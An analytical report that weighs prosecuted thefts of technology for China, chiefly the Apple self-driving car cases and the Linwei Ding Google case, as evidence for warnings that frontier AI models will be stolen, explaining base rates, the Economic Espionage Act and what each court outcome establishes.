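# Prosecuted thefts of technology for China as evidence on warnings that AI models will be stolen

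## The warnings about AI theft and the use of past cases to judge them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, spend billions of dollars building these models, and since 2023 officials, researchers and executives in the United States have warned that China will steal them. Congress made stealing trade secrets a federal crime in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, and prosecutors have since charged engineers, companies, intelligence officers and hackers with taking car, memory chip, pigment and jet engine designs for Chinese recipients. Those cases offer one way to judge the warnings about AI.

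The warnings differ more in tone than in substance. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called Chinese espionage against AI companies "an active siege". In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026), Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, described "a coordinated campaign to steal and subvert American AI technology". In July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told the House Intelligence Committee that he would expect the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, to be "looking at frontier model companies" (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026).

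Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, gave a congressional commission a less alarming account. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026) called China's incentives to steal American AI "mixed". Lohn thought Chinese companies competed mostly by giving away cheap models that were good enough, while the Chinese government blocked American AI services and steered buyers towards domestic chips. But Lohn also thought the incentives to steal were growing. The best models had begun to give an advantage in cyberattacks, and Anthropic had not generally released one of them, Mythos, so a foreign intelligence service that wanted to examine it would have to steal it.

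### Five claims inside the warnings

Most of the warnings run several claims together, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched. At least five can be tested separately.

1. Attempts are frequent. Arnold repeated a figure from Christopher Wray, the former FBI director, who said that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours. That figure covers targets of every kind, not just AI.
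2. Insiders or hackers carry them out. An insider is a person who takes information to which their job gives them access. H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, spoke at the July 2026 hearing of Chinese efforts to place spies and researchers inside American firms. Google's threat analysts reported that hackers were "increasingly targeting AI assets", model files included, according to CNN (2026).
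3. The Chinese state directs them. Mahmood's "coordinated campaign" implies as much, and so does Cilluffo's picture of the MSS choosing its targets.
4. Victims notice late or never. Arnold complained that the authorities catch spies only after they have got in, and relayed an assessment by the firm Gladstone AI that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to critical AI secrets. If that is right, some thefts have happened without any public sign of them.
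5. The stolen material gives the recipient real capability. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argued that with stolen models Chinese developers could get round American limits on chip exports and draw on billions of dollars of American research.

A case can support one of the warnings' claims without supporting the others. An engineer who copies files to start his own company in China supports the claim about insiders, but his case is little evidence about the state's role. A military hacker's theft is evidence of state involvement, but he may take drawings that no factory in China can use. If a company catches a departing employee at the airport, the case adds to the count of attempts but is some evidence against the claim that victims notice late.

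### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is a set of past cases judged similar enough to a new one to help estimate how likely it is or how it will unfold. A base rate is how often something happens in such a class, for example thefts per company per year. When a jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026, the reporter Sam Sabin wrote in Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* that similar cases could be expected in AI because they had followed in semiconductors. This inference uses chip companies as the reference class, so its reliability depends on how closely AI developers resemble them.

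An example with invented numbers shows how much the base rate depends on that choice. Suppose 400 technology companies each operate for ten years, for a total of 4,000 company-years, and the courts record 20 thefts from them for Chinese recipients. The base rate is 20 ÷ 4,000, or 0.5 per cent per company per year. If 20 of the companies make advanced chips and 8 of the thefts were from those companies, the base rate for chipmakers is 8 thefts ÷ 200 company-years, or 4 per cent.

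Five AI developers over the next five years make 25 company-years. If each company-year carries the same independent risk of theft *r*, where *r* is either of the two rates, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *r*)²⁵.

| Reference class (invented figures) | Thefts | Company-years | Yearly rate | Chance of at least one theft from five AI developers in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technology companies | 20 | 4,000 | 0.5% | about 12% |
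| Advanced chipmakers | 8 | 200 | 4% | about 64% |

Both rows use the same court records. AI developers probably look more like chipmakers, since both hold secrets that a foreign competitor badly wants, which favours the narrower class. But that class contains only eight thefts. If there had been four, the estimate would have been about 40 per cent, and with twelve it would have been about 79 per cent. Narrowing the class further, to AI developers alone, would leave hardly any history to count. Lohn described these companies as "relative upstarts" with little experience of sophisticated espionage.

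A rate based on prosecutions leaves out undiscovered thefts, so it is a minimum, and the size of the shortfall is unknown. If only one theft in four from the chipmakers reached a court, the true yearly rate would be 16 per cent, and at least one theft from the five AI developers would be close to certain.

A few cases picked because they are well documented cannot yield a rate, because there is no denominator. They are better evidence of how a theft unfolds: how the thief got access, what they took, how many months passed before anyone noticed, and who received it. Even this evidence is skewed, because thefts that nobody discovers are never prosecuted. Prosecuted cases can show how long discovery took, but not how often thefts went undiscovered.

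### What a thief could take from an AI company

American law protects a company's confidential technology mainly as trade secrets. Under the statutory test described in Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The measures need not be extreme. In one case an appeals court pointed to a tyre factory's fence, its security checkpoint and the confidentiality agreements that visitors signed, and added that a company need not withhold information about its machines from employees who need them for their work. An insider who is authorised to see a secret can therefore still steal it.

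The trade secrets that matter most for AI are model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without repeating the research or training. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building or training models, and many are short enough to write down or remember. Both meet the statutory definition of a trade secret as long as the company guards them. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that protection for them. Distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, is a separate matter because it requires no access to the weights, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out.

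The criminal law covers algorithmic secrets less clearly. The Justice Department has argued that an employee can steal a trade secret by memorising it, but it also says in its guidance that the Act does not cover people who use knowledge and skill they developed lawfully. It adds that physical evidence of copying helps prosecutors answer the defence that "great minds think alike". Prosecutors thus have good reason to prefer cases with a download log. An employee who carries a training method to a new job in their head is much less likely to appear in the record of prosecutions, however valuable the method.

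How much stolen weights or training methods would help a recipient is disputed. Lohn drew a comparison with the machines that print the most advanced chips, which a thief would struggle to build even with the full designs, and which take teams of engineers with decades of experience to keep running. Using stolen weights may take less of that experience, since the thief already has a working copy of the model, while using stolen training methods may take more.

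### The two offences in the Economic Espionage Act

The Act created two crimes under Title 18 of the US Code. Economic espionage (Section 1831) requires a link to a foreign government, while theft of trade secrets (Section 1832) does not. For both, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied, passed on or received the information without authorisation, and that it was a trade secret. Courts have disagreed over how much the defendant must have understood about the material, though a federal appeals court has held that knowing it was proprietary is enough. The table shows the differences between the two crimes as listed by the Congressional Research Service.

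| | Theft of trade secrets (Section 1832) | Economic espionage (Section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner, including the thief | A foreign government, or an instrumentality or agent of one |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Economic, strategic, tactical or reputational |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intent | Intent or knowledge |
| Harm to the owner | The defendant must intend it or know that it will follow | Not an element |
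| Link to interstate or foreign commerce | Required | Not required |
| Maximum prison term for each count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Standard maximum fine for an individual | $250,000 | $5 million |

The second offence, economic espionage, does not require that a foreign government directed the theft. It applies to a person "intending or knowing that the offense will benefit" a foreign government, so the test is the defendant's state of mind. Lawyers for Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, argued before trial that the charge could not stand because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets for Chinese tech companies* (2025). He reasoned that the word "espionage" in the offence's title could not add a requirement that the text lacks. The offence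 also does not require the defendant to have handed the secrets to anyone.

The definition of a foreign instrumentality widens the offence further. It covers any entity "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government", as quoted by the law firm Sidley in *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). A consultant who knowingly sells stolen designs to a state-owned factory can therefore commit economic espionage even if the factory's managers made the deal without any ministry knowing. Selling the same designs to a private Chinese company would normally be only theft of trade secrets. So a conviction under Section 1831 shows that the thief intended the Chinese state to benefit, or knew that it would, but not that the state directed the theft. A conviction under Section 1832 leaves open whether the state was involved, since prosecutors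 may have had evidence that it was and chosen the charge that was easier to prove. The Justice Department's *Economic Espionage* rules also require them to get approval from the Assistant Attorney General for National Security before charging economic espionage.

Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum sentences as the completed crime, and courts have upheld such charges even where the information was not a trade secret, as long as the defendant believed it was. Some convictions under the Act therefore involve no loss of technology.

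Even for completed thefts, jurors do not have to decide whether anyone gained or whether the owner lost anything. An intended benefit is enough. A trial may therefore never settle whether stolen material gives the recipient real capability, though lawyers sometimes argue about it when they dispute what a secret was worth. Prosecutors also do not have to prove when the owner noticed the theft, but the date tends to come out in testimony about how the investigation began.

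### What each legal outcome establishes

An indictment is an accusation, and it shows what prosecutors believed they could prove. Prosecutors present evidence to a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens, who decide whether there is probable cause to believe that the person committed the crime, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. Probable cause is a low standard of proof, and the defence has not yet presented its case. But if the accused stays in China, beyond the reach of American courts, the indictment may remain the only detailed public account.

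A defendant who pleads guilty admits every element of the counts in the plea, and the judge must find a factual basis for the plea before accepting it. The plea is therefore strong evidence on those counts. It is no evidence on counts that prosecutors drop in exchange, so an engineer who admits stealing trade secrets while prosecutors drop an espionage count has conceded nothing about a foreign government. Because there is no trial, nobody cross-examines witnesses on the agreed version of events.

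To convict, jurors must unanimously find every element of a count proved beyond reasonable doubt. An acquittal means only that prosecutors did not meet that standard, and because jurors give no reasons, outsiders can seldom tell which element was not proved. In one such case, a Washington jury acquitted a former Federal Reserve adviser of conspiring to steal confidential data for Chinese intelligence (Berg, 2026, *Ex-Fed Adviser Acquitted Of Espionage Conspiracy Charge*).

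Judges can acquit too, even after a jury has convicted, if they conclude that no rational jury could have found the charge proved. These rulings are more informative than jury verdicts because judges give written reasons. In August 2026 Chhabria threw out Ding's seven economic espionage convictions for lack of proof that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reported. The seven theft convictions stood. Prosecutors can appeal against such an acquittal, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

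The criminal standard of proof exists to protect defendants, so someone estimating a risk need not adopt it. Evidence too weak to convict a person can still make it more likely than not that a state was involved. But that conclusion is an estimate that no court has confirmed.

A dismissal ends a charge without any finding on whether the defendant committed the crime. Prosecutors cannot bring the charge again if the dismissal is "with prejudice", but otherwise they may. They drop charges for many reasons, from a missing witness to a change of policy, and do not always disclose them. In July 2026, less than a week into the trial, the Justice Department dropped its case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, with prejudice. Sidley found no explanation in the notice. Such a dismissal proves neither theft nor innocence, so any evidence already on the public record has to be weighed on its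 own merits.

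## Apple's self-driving car engineers

Federal prosecutors in California have charged three former engineers on Apple's secret self-driving car project with theft of trade secrets, which requires no link to a foreign government. Xiaolang Zhang pleaded guilty, Jizhong Chen pleaded not guilty, and Weibao Wang flew to China almost five years before prosecutors charged him. Each man had taken or applied for a job with a Chinese developer of self-driving cars or its American subsidiary.

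### Xiaolang Zhang

Most of the public detail about Zhang comes from *Criminal Complaint* (Proudfoot 2018), an FBI agent's affidavit setting out the grounds for his arrest. Zhang joined Apple in December 2015 and designed and tested circuit boards that analysed data from the car's sensors. About 5,000 of Apple's more than 135,000 employees were cleared to know about the project, and about 2,700 people, including Zhang, could open at least one of its confidential databases. In his first week he attended secrecy training, where Apple told staff not to give even family members access to information about the project.

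Zhang took paternity leave from 1 to 28 April 2018 and travelled to China with his family. On Monday 30 April he told his supervisor that he was resigning to move back to China, where his mother was ill. Later in the meeting he said he intended to work for Xpeng, an electric car company based in Guangzhou and also known as XMotors. The supervisor found him evasive and called in a member of Apple's security staff. Zhang handed over two iPhones and a MacBook, and Apple immediately cut off his access to its network and buildings.

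The next day Apple began to review Zhang's network activity. One database had logged 581 rows of activity by him on Saturday 28 April, compared with 610 in the whole of the previous month. A second database, which held technical documents, had logged 3,390 rows that weekend, compared with 1,484 from July 2017 to March 2018. Most of his activity in the days before he resigned was bulk searching and downloading. The rows are log entries rather than files, so they show how abruptly his behaviour changed but not how many documents he took.

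Apple also checked its security cameras, which had recorded Zhang at about 9.14 p.m. on the Saturday, while he was still on leave. He went into the project's hardware and software labs and left less than an hour later with a keyboard, some cables and a large box.

When Apple interviewed him on 2 May, Zhang at first denied being on the campus during his leave or taking any Apple property. After the interviewers told him they knew about the Saturday visit, he admitted copying material from the databases and sending it to his wife's laptop by AirDrop, Apple's wireless file transfer. He also admitted taking two circuit boards and a Linux server from the hardware lab. He said he had thought the hardware would be useful in another job at Apple, which he had been discussing before his leave, and that he wanted to study the data out of personal interest.

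News reports have described the evidence about the hardware imprecisely. Hearing (2022) wrote in *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee* that cameras had captured Zhang stealing the boards and the server. But according to the complaint, Zhang said he had removed them before his leave began, and Proudfoot did not identify what was in the box.

Zhang left the interview and came back in less than an hour with the laptop, the server and the boards. Apple found a folder of about 40 GB on the laptop, and its investigators later judged about 60 per cent of the laptop's data to be "highly problematic". Hearing and other reporters put the amount he transferred at 24 GB, a figure that does not appear in the complaint. Someone probably calculated it as 60 per cent of the 40 GB folder, although Apple gave that percentage for the whole laptop.

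The FBI searched Zhang's home on 27 June. He told the agents that he had copied the files because he had to return his work laptop and wanted to keep access to them. On 7 July he bought a last-minute ticket to Hangzhou via Beijing, and agents arrested him at San Jose airport after he went through security. He was travelling alone but had a return ticket, though several headlines said he was fleeing the country. Judge Edward Davila later ruled that he was still a flight risk and had to keep wearing an electronic tracker, as iMore's *Engineer who stole Apple car secrets must remain electronically monitored* reported.

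### What Zhang admitted in court

The indictment contained a single count, over a 25-page document with schematic drawings of a circuit board for the car, according to *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Prosecutors did not charge him over the server, the boards or the rest of the data.

Zhang pleaded not guilty in July 2018 and changed his plea to guilty on 22 August 2022, according to the *Criminal Minutes* (2022) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The plea agreement is sealed, so the version of events he accepted is not public. By pleading guilty, he admitted stealing the document to benefit someone other than Apple. That person could have been Zhang himself, so the plea is not evidence that Xpeng requested or received the schematics. In May 2018 Zhang had denied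 sending the files anywhere beyond the laptop, and Proudfoot did not allege that he had. CBT News reported that Xpeng said it had no dispute with Apple and no involvement in the case.

Prosecutors asked for one year out of a possible ten, arguing that prison would deter other Silicon Valley employees, according to Law360's *USA v. Zhang*. On 5 February 2024 Davila sentenced Zhang to 120 days, followed by three years of supervised release. He imposed no fine but ordered Zhang to pay $146,984 in restitution, according to the same court's *Criminal Minutes* (2024). The two sides had agreed on that sum and the minutes don't explain it, so it is weak evidence of what the schematics were worth.

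Prosecutors requested part of the leniency. Davila granted their motion under Section 5K1.1 of the sentencing guidelines, which allows a lower sentence for defendants who substantially help investigate or prosecute someone else. The minutes give no details of the help. Davila also ordered Zhang to forfeit seized items, including confidential documents from two chip companies, Marvell and TSMC. The theft count did not cover those documents, and how Zhang got them is not public.

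### Jizhong Chen

Chen, a hardware engineer, had been at Apple for about six months when a colleague saw him taking photographs with a wide-angle lens inside the project's secure workspace. That was on 11 January 2019, according to the South China Morning Post. The colleague reported him to security staff (Laursen, 2019, *Apple Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Car Secrets*).

Apple then examined Chen's personal devices and found about 100 photographs taken inside an Apple building and more than 2,000 confidential files, including manuals and schematics. One image showed an assembly drawing for a wiring harness, and another showed how the car's software connected its sensors to its controls. According to the complaint, quoted in Digital Guardian's *Second Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Car Trade Secrets from Apple*, Chen had backed up his entire work computer to a personal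 hard drive.

Prosecutors said Chen admitted taking the photographs and backing up the files. He called the copies an "insurance policy", according to *Chinese engineer charged in theft of Apple car secrets* (2019). He had not told Apple that he had applied for a job with a self-driving car company in China. Agents arrested him the day before he was due to fly there. A complete backup is ambiguous evidence of intent because it includes everything on the machine. The photographs are harder to explain that way, but his admission that he made copies is not an admission that he meant anyone to profit from them.

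Davila later let Chen take off his electronic tracker. The last public information on the case is from August 2022, when CBT News reported that Chen had pleaded not guilty and had a hearing set for 29 August. No plea deal, verdict or dismissal appears to have become public by December 2026, so the charge remains unproven.

### Weibao Wang

Wang joined the project as a software engineer in March 2016 and worked on algorithms for labelling real-world objects. The *Indictment* (2023) from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleges that in November 2017 he accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company, identified only as "Company One", that was developing self-driving cars. He resigned from Apple by email more than four months later, on 3 April 2018, and did not say where he was going, even in his exit interview. His last day was 16 April.

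In May 2018, Apple staff reviewed access logs and found that Wang had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his final days at Apple. Prosecutors do not explain what prompted the review. Apple was also investigating Zhang that month, and the FBI searched both men's homes on 27 June, so one investigation may well have led to the other. If so, Apple might never have found out about Wang without Zhang's awkward resignation meeting.

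During the search Wang told the agents he had no plans to travel. At about 8.34 that evening he bought a one-way ticket to Guangzhou, and his flight left San Francisco shortly before midnight. Agents had already seized his devices, and prosecutors allege that investigators found the project's entire source code on them.

The six counts against Wang cover the source code, the car's tracking and planning software, its system architecture and descriptions of its hardware. Five are dated April 2018. The sixth, for the source code, is dated August 2016, five months after he joined, which would mean he took it long before he accepted the new job. But prosecutors also allege that the code on his devices matched the project's code as it stood around the time he left, so the copy they found cannot simply date from 2016.

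A grand jury indicted Wang under seal in April 2023, and prosecutors announced the charges that May. By then he was in China. Just Auto cited reports that he had become an executive at Jidu, an electric car venture of the Chinese companies Baidu and Geely. Jidu was founded in 2021, so it cannot be the company that hired him in 2017. As of December 2026, he appears not to have been arrested or to have appeared in court, and a court is unlikely to test the allegations while he stays in China.

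### Copying files before joining a competitor

In all three cases the employee used access that Apple had given him for his work, so the restrictions on who could enter the databases did not stop him. Zhang and, according to prosecutors, Wang took most of the material within days of leaving. The dates are less clear for Chen, who had applied for a new job but, as far as is known, had not resigned.

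Bulk copying just before a resignation is easy to spot in the logs. But by Proudfoot's account, Apple examined Zhang's activity only after he had resigned, and it examined Wang's after he had left. Chen's colleague noticed a camera rather than a download. An engineer who copied a few documents a week over two years, then left on good terms for an unremarkable job, would not have caused a spike in the logs or made a supervisor suspicious. The prosecuted cases therefore probably overrepresent people who copied in a hurry.

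The same pattern appears in lawsuits where the new employer is American. Fortune (2025) reported that Apple had sued Di Liu, a former design engineer on its Vision Pro headset, that year, alleging that he stole trade secrets before joining Snap, a Californian company with its own headset. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) described Apple's suit against OpenAI as one of several disputes over departing employees. Apple had sued the chip start-up Rivos in 2022 and settled in 2024. Waymo had accused a former engineer of taking self-driving technology to Uber, and that case settled in 2018.

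Apple has made a similar claim against a Chinese company. It alleges that Chen Shi, who worked on sensors for the Apple Watch, hid his plans to join the phone maker Oppo while he collected confidential documents and held dozens of one-on-one meetings with technical staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Claims Ex-Employee, China's Oppo Stole Trade Secrets* (2025). A judge has since refused to dismiss the claims against Oppo, according to AppleInsider's *Oppo can't get accusations of Apple Watch trade secret theft dismissed* (2026). These are civil allegations, and a settlement does not establish whether they were true. Still, they make it hard to treat copying files before leaving a job as a specifically Chinese method, since an engineer who changes jobs has a reason to do it wherever the next employer is based.

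### The state's role and the use of the files

Prosecutors have not alleged in any of the three criminal cases that the Chinese government directed the engineer or received anything from him. They did present Wang's case as part of a wider US effort to keep advanced technology from hostile states. In *Former Apple Employee Charged With Theft Of Trade Secrets*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, US attorney Ismail Ramsey welcomed the work of the Disruptive Technology Task Force, which the government had set up for that purpose. The charges, however, concern commercial theft. They do not rule out a state role, but the cases do not support the claim that Beijing coordinates such thefts.

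There is also no public evidence that a company in China used any of the material. Apple got the laptop, the server and the circuit boards back within days of Zhang's copying. He could have made another copy first, but nobody has publicly shown that he did. Chen never boarded his flight, and Apple had already found the files on his devices.

Wang's case comes closest to showing that Apple's files were used at another company. Prosecutors allege that most of the files named in the charges were last opened after he left Apple, while he was working for Company One's subsidiary. He had worked there for more than two months before the search. But opening the files does not prove he used them at work, and prosecutors do not allege that he gave them to his employer. Comparing the companies' products would not show whether the files were used either, because Apple has never sold a car.

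## Google's AI supercomputer documents: the Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account and founded an AI company in China while still working for Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria later acquitted him of economic espionage and sentenced him to just under a year in prison for the thefts. The case is closer than the Apple cases to the warnings that AI models will be stolen, because Google builds frontier models, but Ding took no model weights.

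Most of the chronology comes from the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the revised charges on which Ding stood trial. The surviving convictions establish that he stole the trade secrets, but not every date and email in the indictment, because jurors had to agree only on the elements of each count.

### The uploads and the two Chinese start-ups

Google hired Ding in 2019. He worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, where Google trains its AI models and runs them for users. Part of his job was to make graphics processing units (GPUs), chips widely used for AI, run efficiently. That work gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines and the software that connects them.

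From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, Ding periodically uploaded Google files to a personal Google Cloud account. He copied their contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those from Google's network. Prosecutors said this helped him evade immediate detection, presumably because Google's monitoring did not recognise a new PDF as a copy of a restricted document. The method would be of little use for stealing model weights, which are far larger than any document.

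Ding's first known contact with a Chinese employer came within a month of his first upload. From 13 June 2022 he received emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that planned to develop software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. The emails indicated that the chief executive had offered him a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 and, from about December, joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. On 17 April 2023 the chief executive told potential investors that Ding was the company's chief technology officer. Prosecutors did not allege that Rongshu had asked for Google's documents or received any.

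By 30 May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. It proposed to build a cluster management system, the software that divides work among thousands of chips so that they act as one supercomputer. Ding applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, which accepted Zhisuan. In November he agreed to give a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 per cent of the company in return for capital.

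Ding pitched Zhisuan at a MiraclePlus investor conference in Beijing on 24 November 2023. According to The Wire China, which described him as a mid-level engineer at Google, he claimed on one slide to be among "fewer than 10 people worldwide" who had built or could build computing platforms of the size he proposed. Five days later he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document about Google's platform that included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He had not told Google about Rongshu or Zhisuan.

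### How Google found out

Google allowed only employees with related work to access the documents Ding copied. It required two-factor authentication and a recognised device for access to its network. A data loss prevention system, which watches for sensitive material leaving a network, monitored and logged certain transfers. Google also logged uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and automatically limited the network access of employees who travelled to China.

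Automated tools and human analysts also compared the locations of employees' logins and badge scans. If someone's badge opened a door in California while their account was in use from an address elsewhere, the system generated an "Impossible Location Signal" and notified the security team.

These security measures did not stop Ding from uploading documents for nearly a year. The access restrictions could not stop him because he was allowed to read the documents. Google's investigators later found the uploads in the company's records, but nobody had acted on them at the time.

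Google first detected a later upload, which Ding made to a second personal account on 2 December 2023 while in China. An investigator questioned him on 8 December. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave the company. He then signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and had "permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies" of non-public information from his job. He did not mention the files he had already uploaded to his first personal account.

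Google does not seem to have checked the statement against Ding's earlier activity, because it discovered the older uploads only three weeks later. The delay gave him time to make another copy. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports trial evidence that he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He emailed his resignation on 26 December, so he downloaded them after signing the statement. On 14 December he had booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

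Ding's appearance at the Beijing conference as Zhisuan's chief executive exposed him. Google learned of it on or about 29 December, though the indictment does not explain how. Google then suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

Investigators also watched footage from the entrance to Ding's building, which showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China. The employee said that Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at the office. On 8 December, Ding also told the investigator that he planned to stay at Google. The scans could have set off the location signal if Ding had logged in from a Chinese address on those days, but prosecutors did not say whether they had.

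Google collected Ding's work laptop and phone from his home on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched the home on 6 January, the day before his flight, and searched his two online accounts a week later. The first account still held more than 1,000 files of confidential Google information, including all the trade secrets that prosecutors later charged him with stealing. Agents arrested him on 6 March, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

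The detection lag, the time from the first known theft to the owner's discovery, was just over 19 months. Apple discovered Xiaolang Zhang's copying within days, but much of the difference is because Zhang resigned promptly, while Ding stayed at Google for almost eight months after his last upload to the first account. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which company had better monitoring. If Ding had raised money privately instead of at a conference, he might have caught his flight before anyone searched his history, although his resignation might still have prompted a review.

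The case is good evidence that victims notice thefts late. Google had the relevant records, a security team that analysed them and an earlier incident involving the same employee, but it did not know what to look for until it learned about his business in Beijing.

### What Ding took

The seven categories of trade secret in the charges all concerned the computers on which Google trains and runs AI models.

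- Two categories covered Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs itself. The documents included instruction sets, internal specifications and details of how the chips, machines and larger systems perform.
- Another covered the software that manages TPUs and lets thousands of them communicate and share work.
- Two covered the machines Google built around GPUs bought from another company, and the equivalent software for those.
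- The last two covered a network card, which Google calls a SmartNIC, and its software. The card takes over networking tasks from a server's main processor so that data can move quickly between machines.

None of the categories included a trained model, its weights or the methods used to train it. The material was mostly design documents and specifications, so a recipient would still have had to write software and build or buy the hardware. Zhisuan planned to make cluster software, so it could probably have used the GPU software designs most directly. The TPU specifications would have been more useful to a company that designed chips. Ding's claim that Zhisuan needed only to copy and improve Google's platform was part of a sales pitch, so it is weak evidence that the documents would have made this possible.

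Published figures for the size of the theft range from 105 documents to 14,000 pages because sources counted different things. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gave the fullest breakdown, which came from a hearing in May 2026.

| Published figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 files | Unique files with confidential information in the first cloud account | Department of Justice, indictment |
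| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | The government's later total for the uploads in 2022 and 2023 | Courthouse News |
| 105 documents | Documents that the government said contained trade secrets | Courthouse News |
| More than 2,000 pages | Confidential pages "containing Google's AI trade secrets" | Department of Justice, after the verdict |

The 2,000 pages are probably the combined length of the 105 documents, though neither source links the two figures. If so, those documents averaged about 19 pages each, compared with 11 for the whole collection, and the prosecution asked jurors to find trade secrets in about 8 per cent of the documents, containing one-seventh of the pages. The other documents were also confidential under Google's rules but played a much smaller part in the case.

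The dates differ for a similar reason. According to the indictment, Ding uploaded files until 2 May 2023, but the charges cover a period that ended on 17 April.

### The trial and the verdict

The defence first disputed that there were any trade secrets to steal. In her opening statement on 12 January 2026, Ding's lawyer Lora Krsulich said Google and prosecutors were trying to turn the company's rules for employees into criminal law. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that she told jurors being a bad employee is not a crime.

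By the end of the trial, the argument had moved to what Ding meant to do with the documents. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told jurors that prosecutors had no evidence that Ding intended to use any of them to benefit his start-up or the Chinese government. He said Ding "intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

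Prosecutors used Ding's own words to show a link to the Chinese state. In November 2023 he circulated a presentation citing an AI plan from the State Council, China's chief administrative authority, and rules issued by seven government agencies. In his application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, he said his product would help China reach international standards in computing power. A Zhisuan memo of 14 December 2023 described plans to sell services to government agencies and universities. Prosecutors also argued that he intended to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom machine-learning chips.

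Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January after three hours of deliberation. Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI counterintelligence official, called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges and said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Even the original verdict did not establish that Ding acted on the government's behalf, since economic espionage does not require state direction.

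### When did Ding intend to benefit the Chinese state?

Chhabria had doubts about the espionage charges before the trial. At a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. That June, he refused to dismiss the charges but wrote that it seemed "dubious" that Ding had been trying to benefit China rather than himself, Law360 reported.

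Ding's main objection after the verdict was about timing. He had finished uploading the charged trade secrets by April 2023, but the evidence of his interest in working with the Chinese state came from September to December. Prosecutors therefore had to show either that he already had this intention in the spring or that he stole the secrets again in the autumn, and they argued both.

Casey Boome, one of the prosecutors, argued that jurors could reasonably find from the later evidence that Ding had, as far back as May 2022, conceived the plan he later carried out, to make Zhisuan succeed by partnering with the Chinese government. Chhabria had already called a similar inference "too great a leap" in May 2026. At a second hearing in June he called it a "real stretch", according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The government's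 own chronology made the inference harder to draw, because in May 2022 Zhisuan was about a year away from being founded, and in June 2022 another start-up was offering Ding a job.

Ding's later conduct also fits a simpler explanation, that he took the documents to advance his career and started looking for state customers once he had a company to promote. Still, people do plan long before they act, and jurors often have to infer a defendant's earlier intent from his later conduct.

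The other argument relied on the download in December 2023. By then Ding had praised China's AI policies to investors and was looking for state customers, so the evidence of intent was much stronger. Prosecutor Roland Chang told the judge that the uploads and the download were "two separate instances of the same crime", because Ding had no authority to take the documents on either occasion. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by the spring. He did not see how moving the stolen files "to a different medium" could be another theft.

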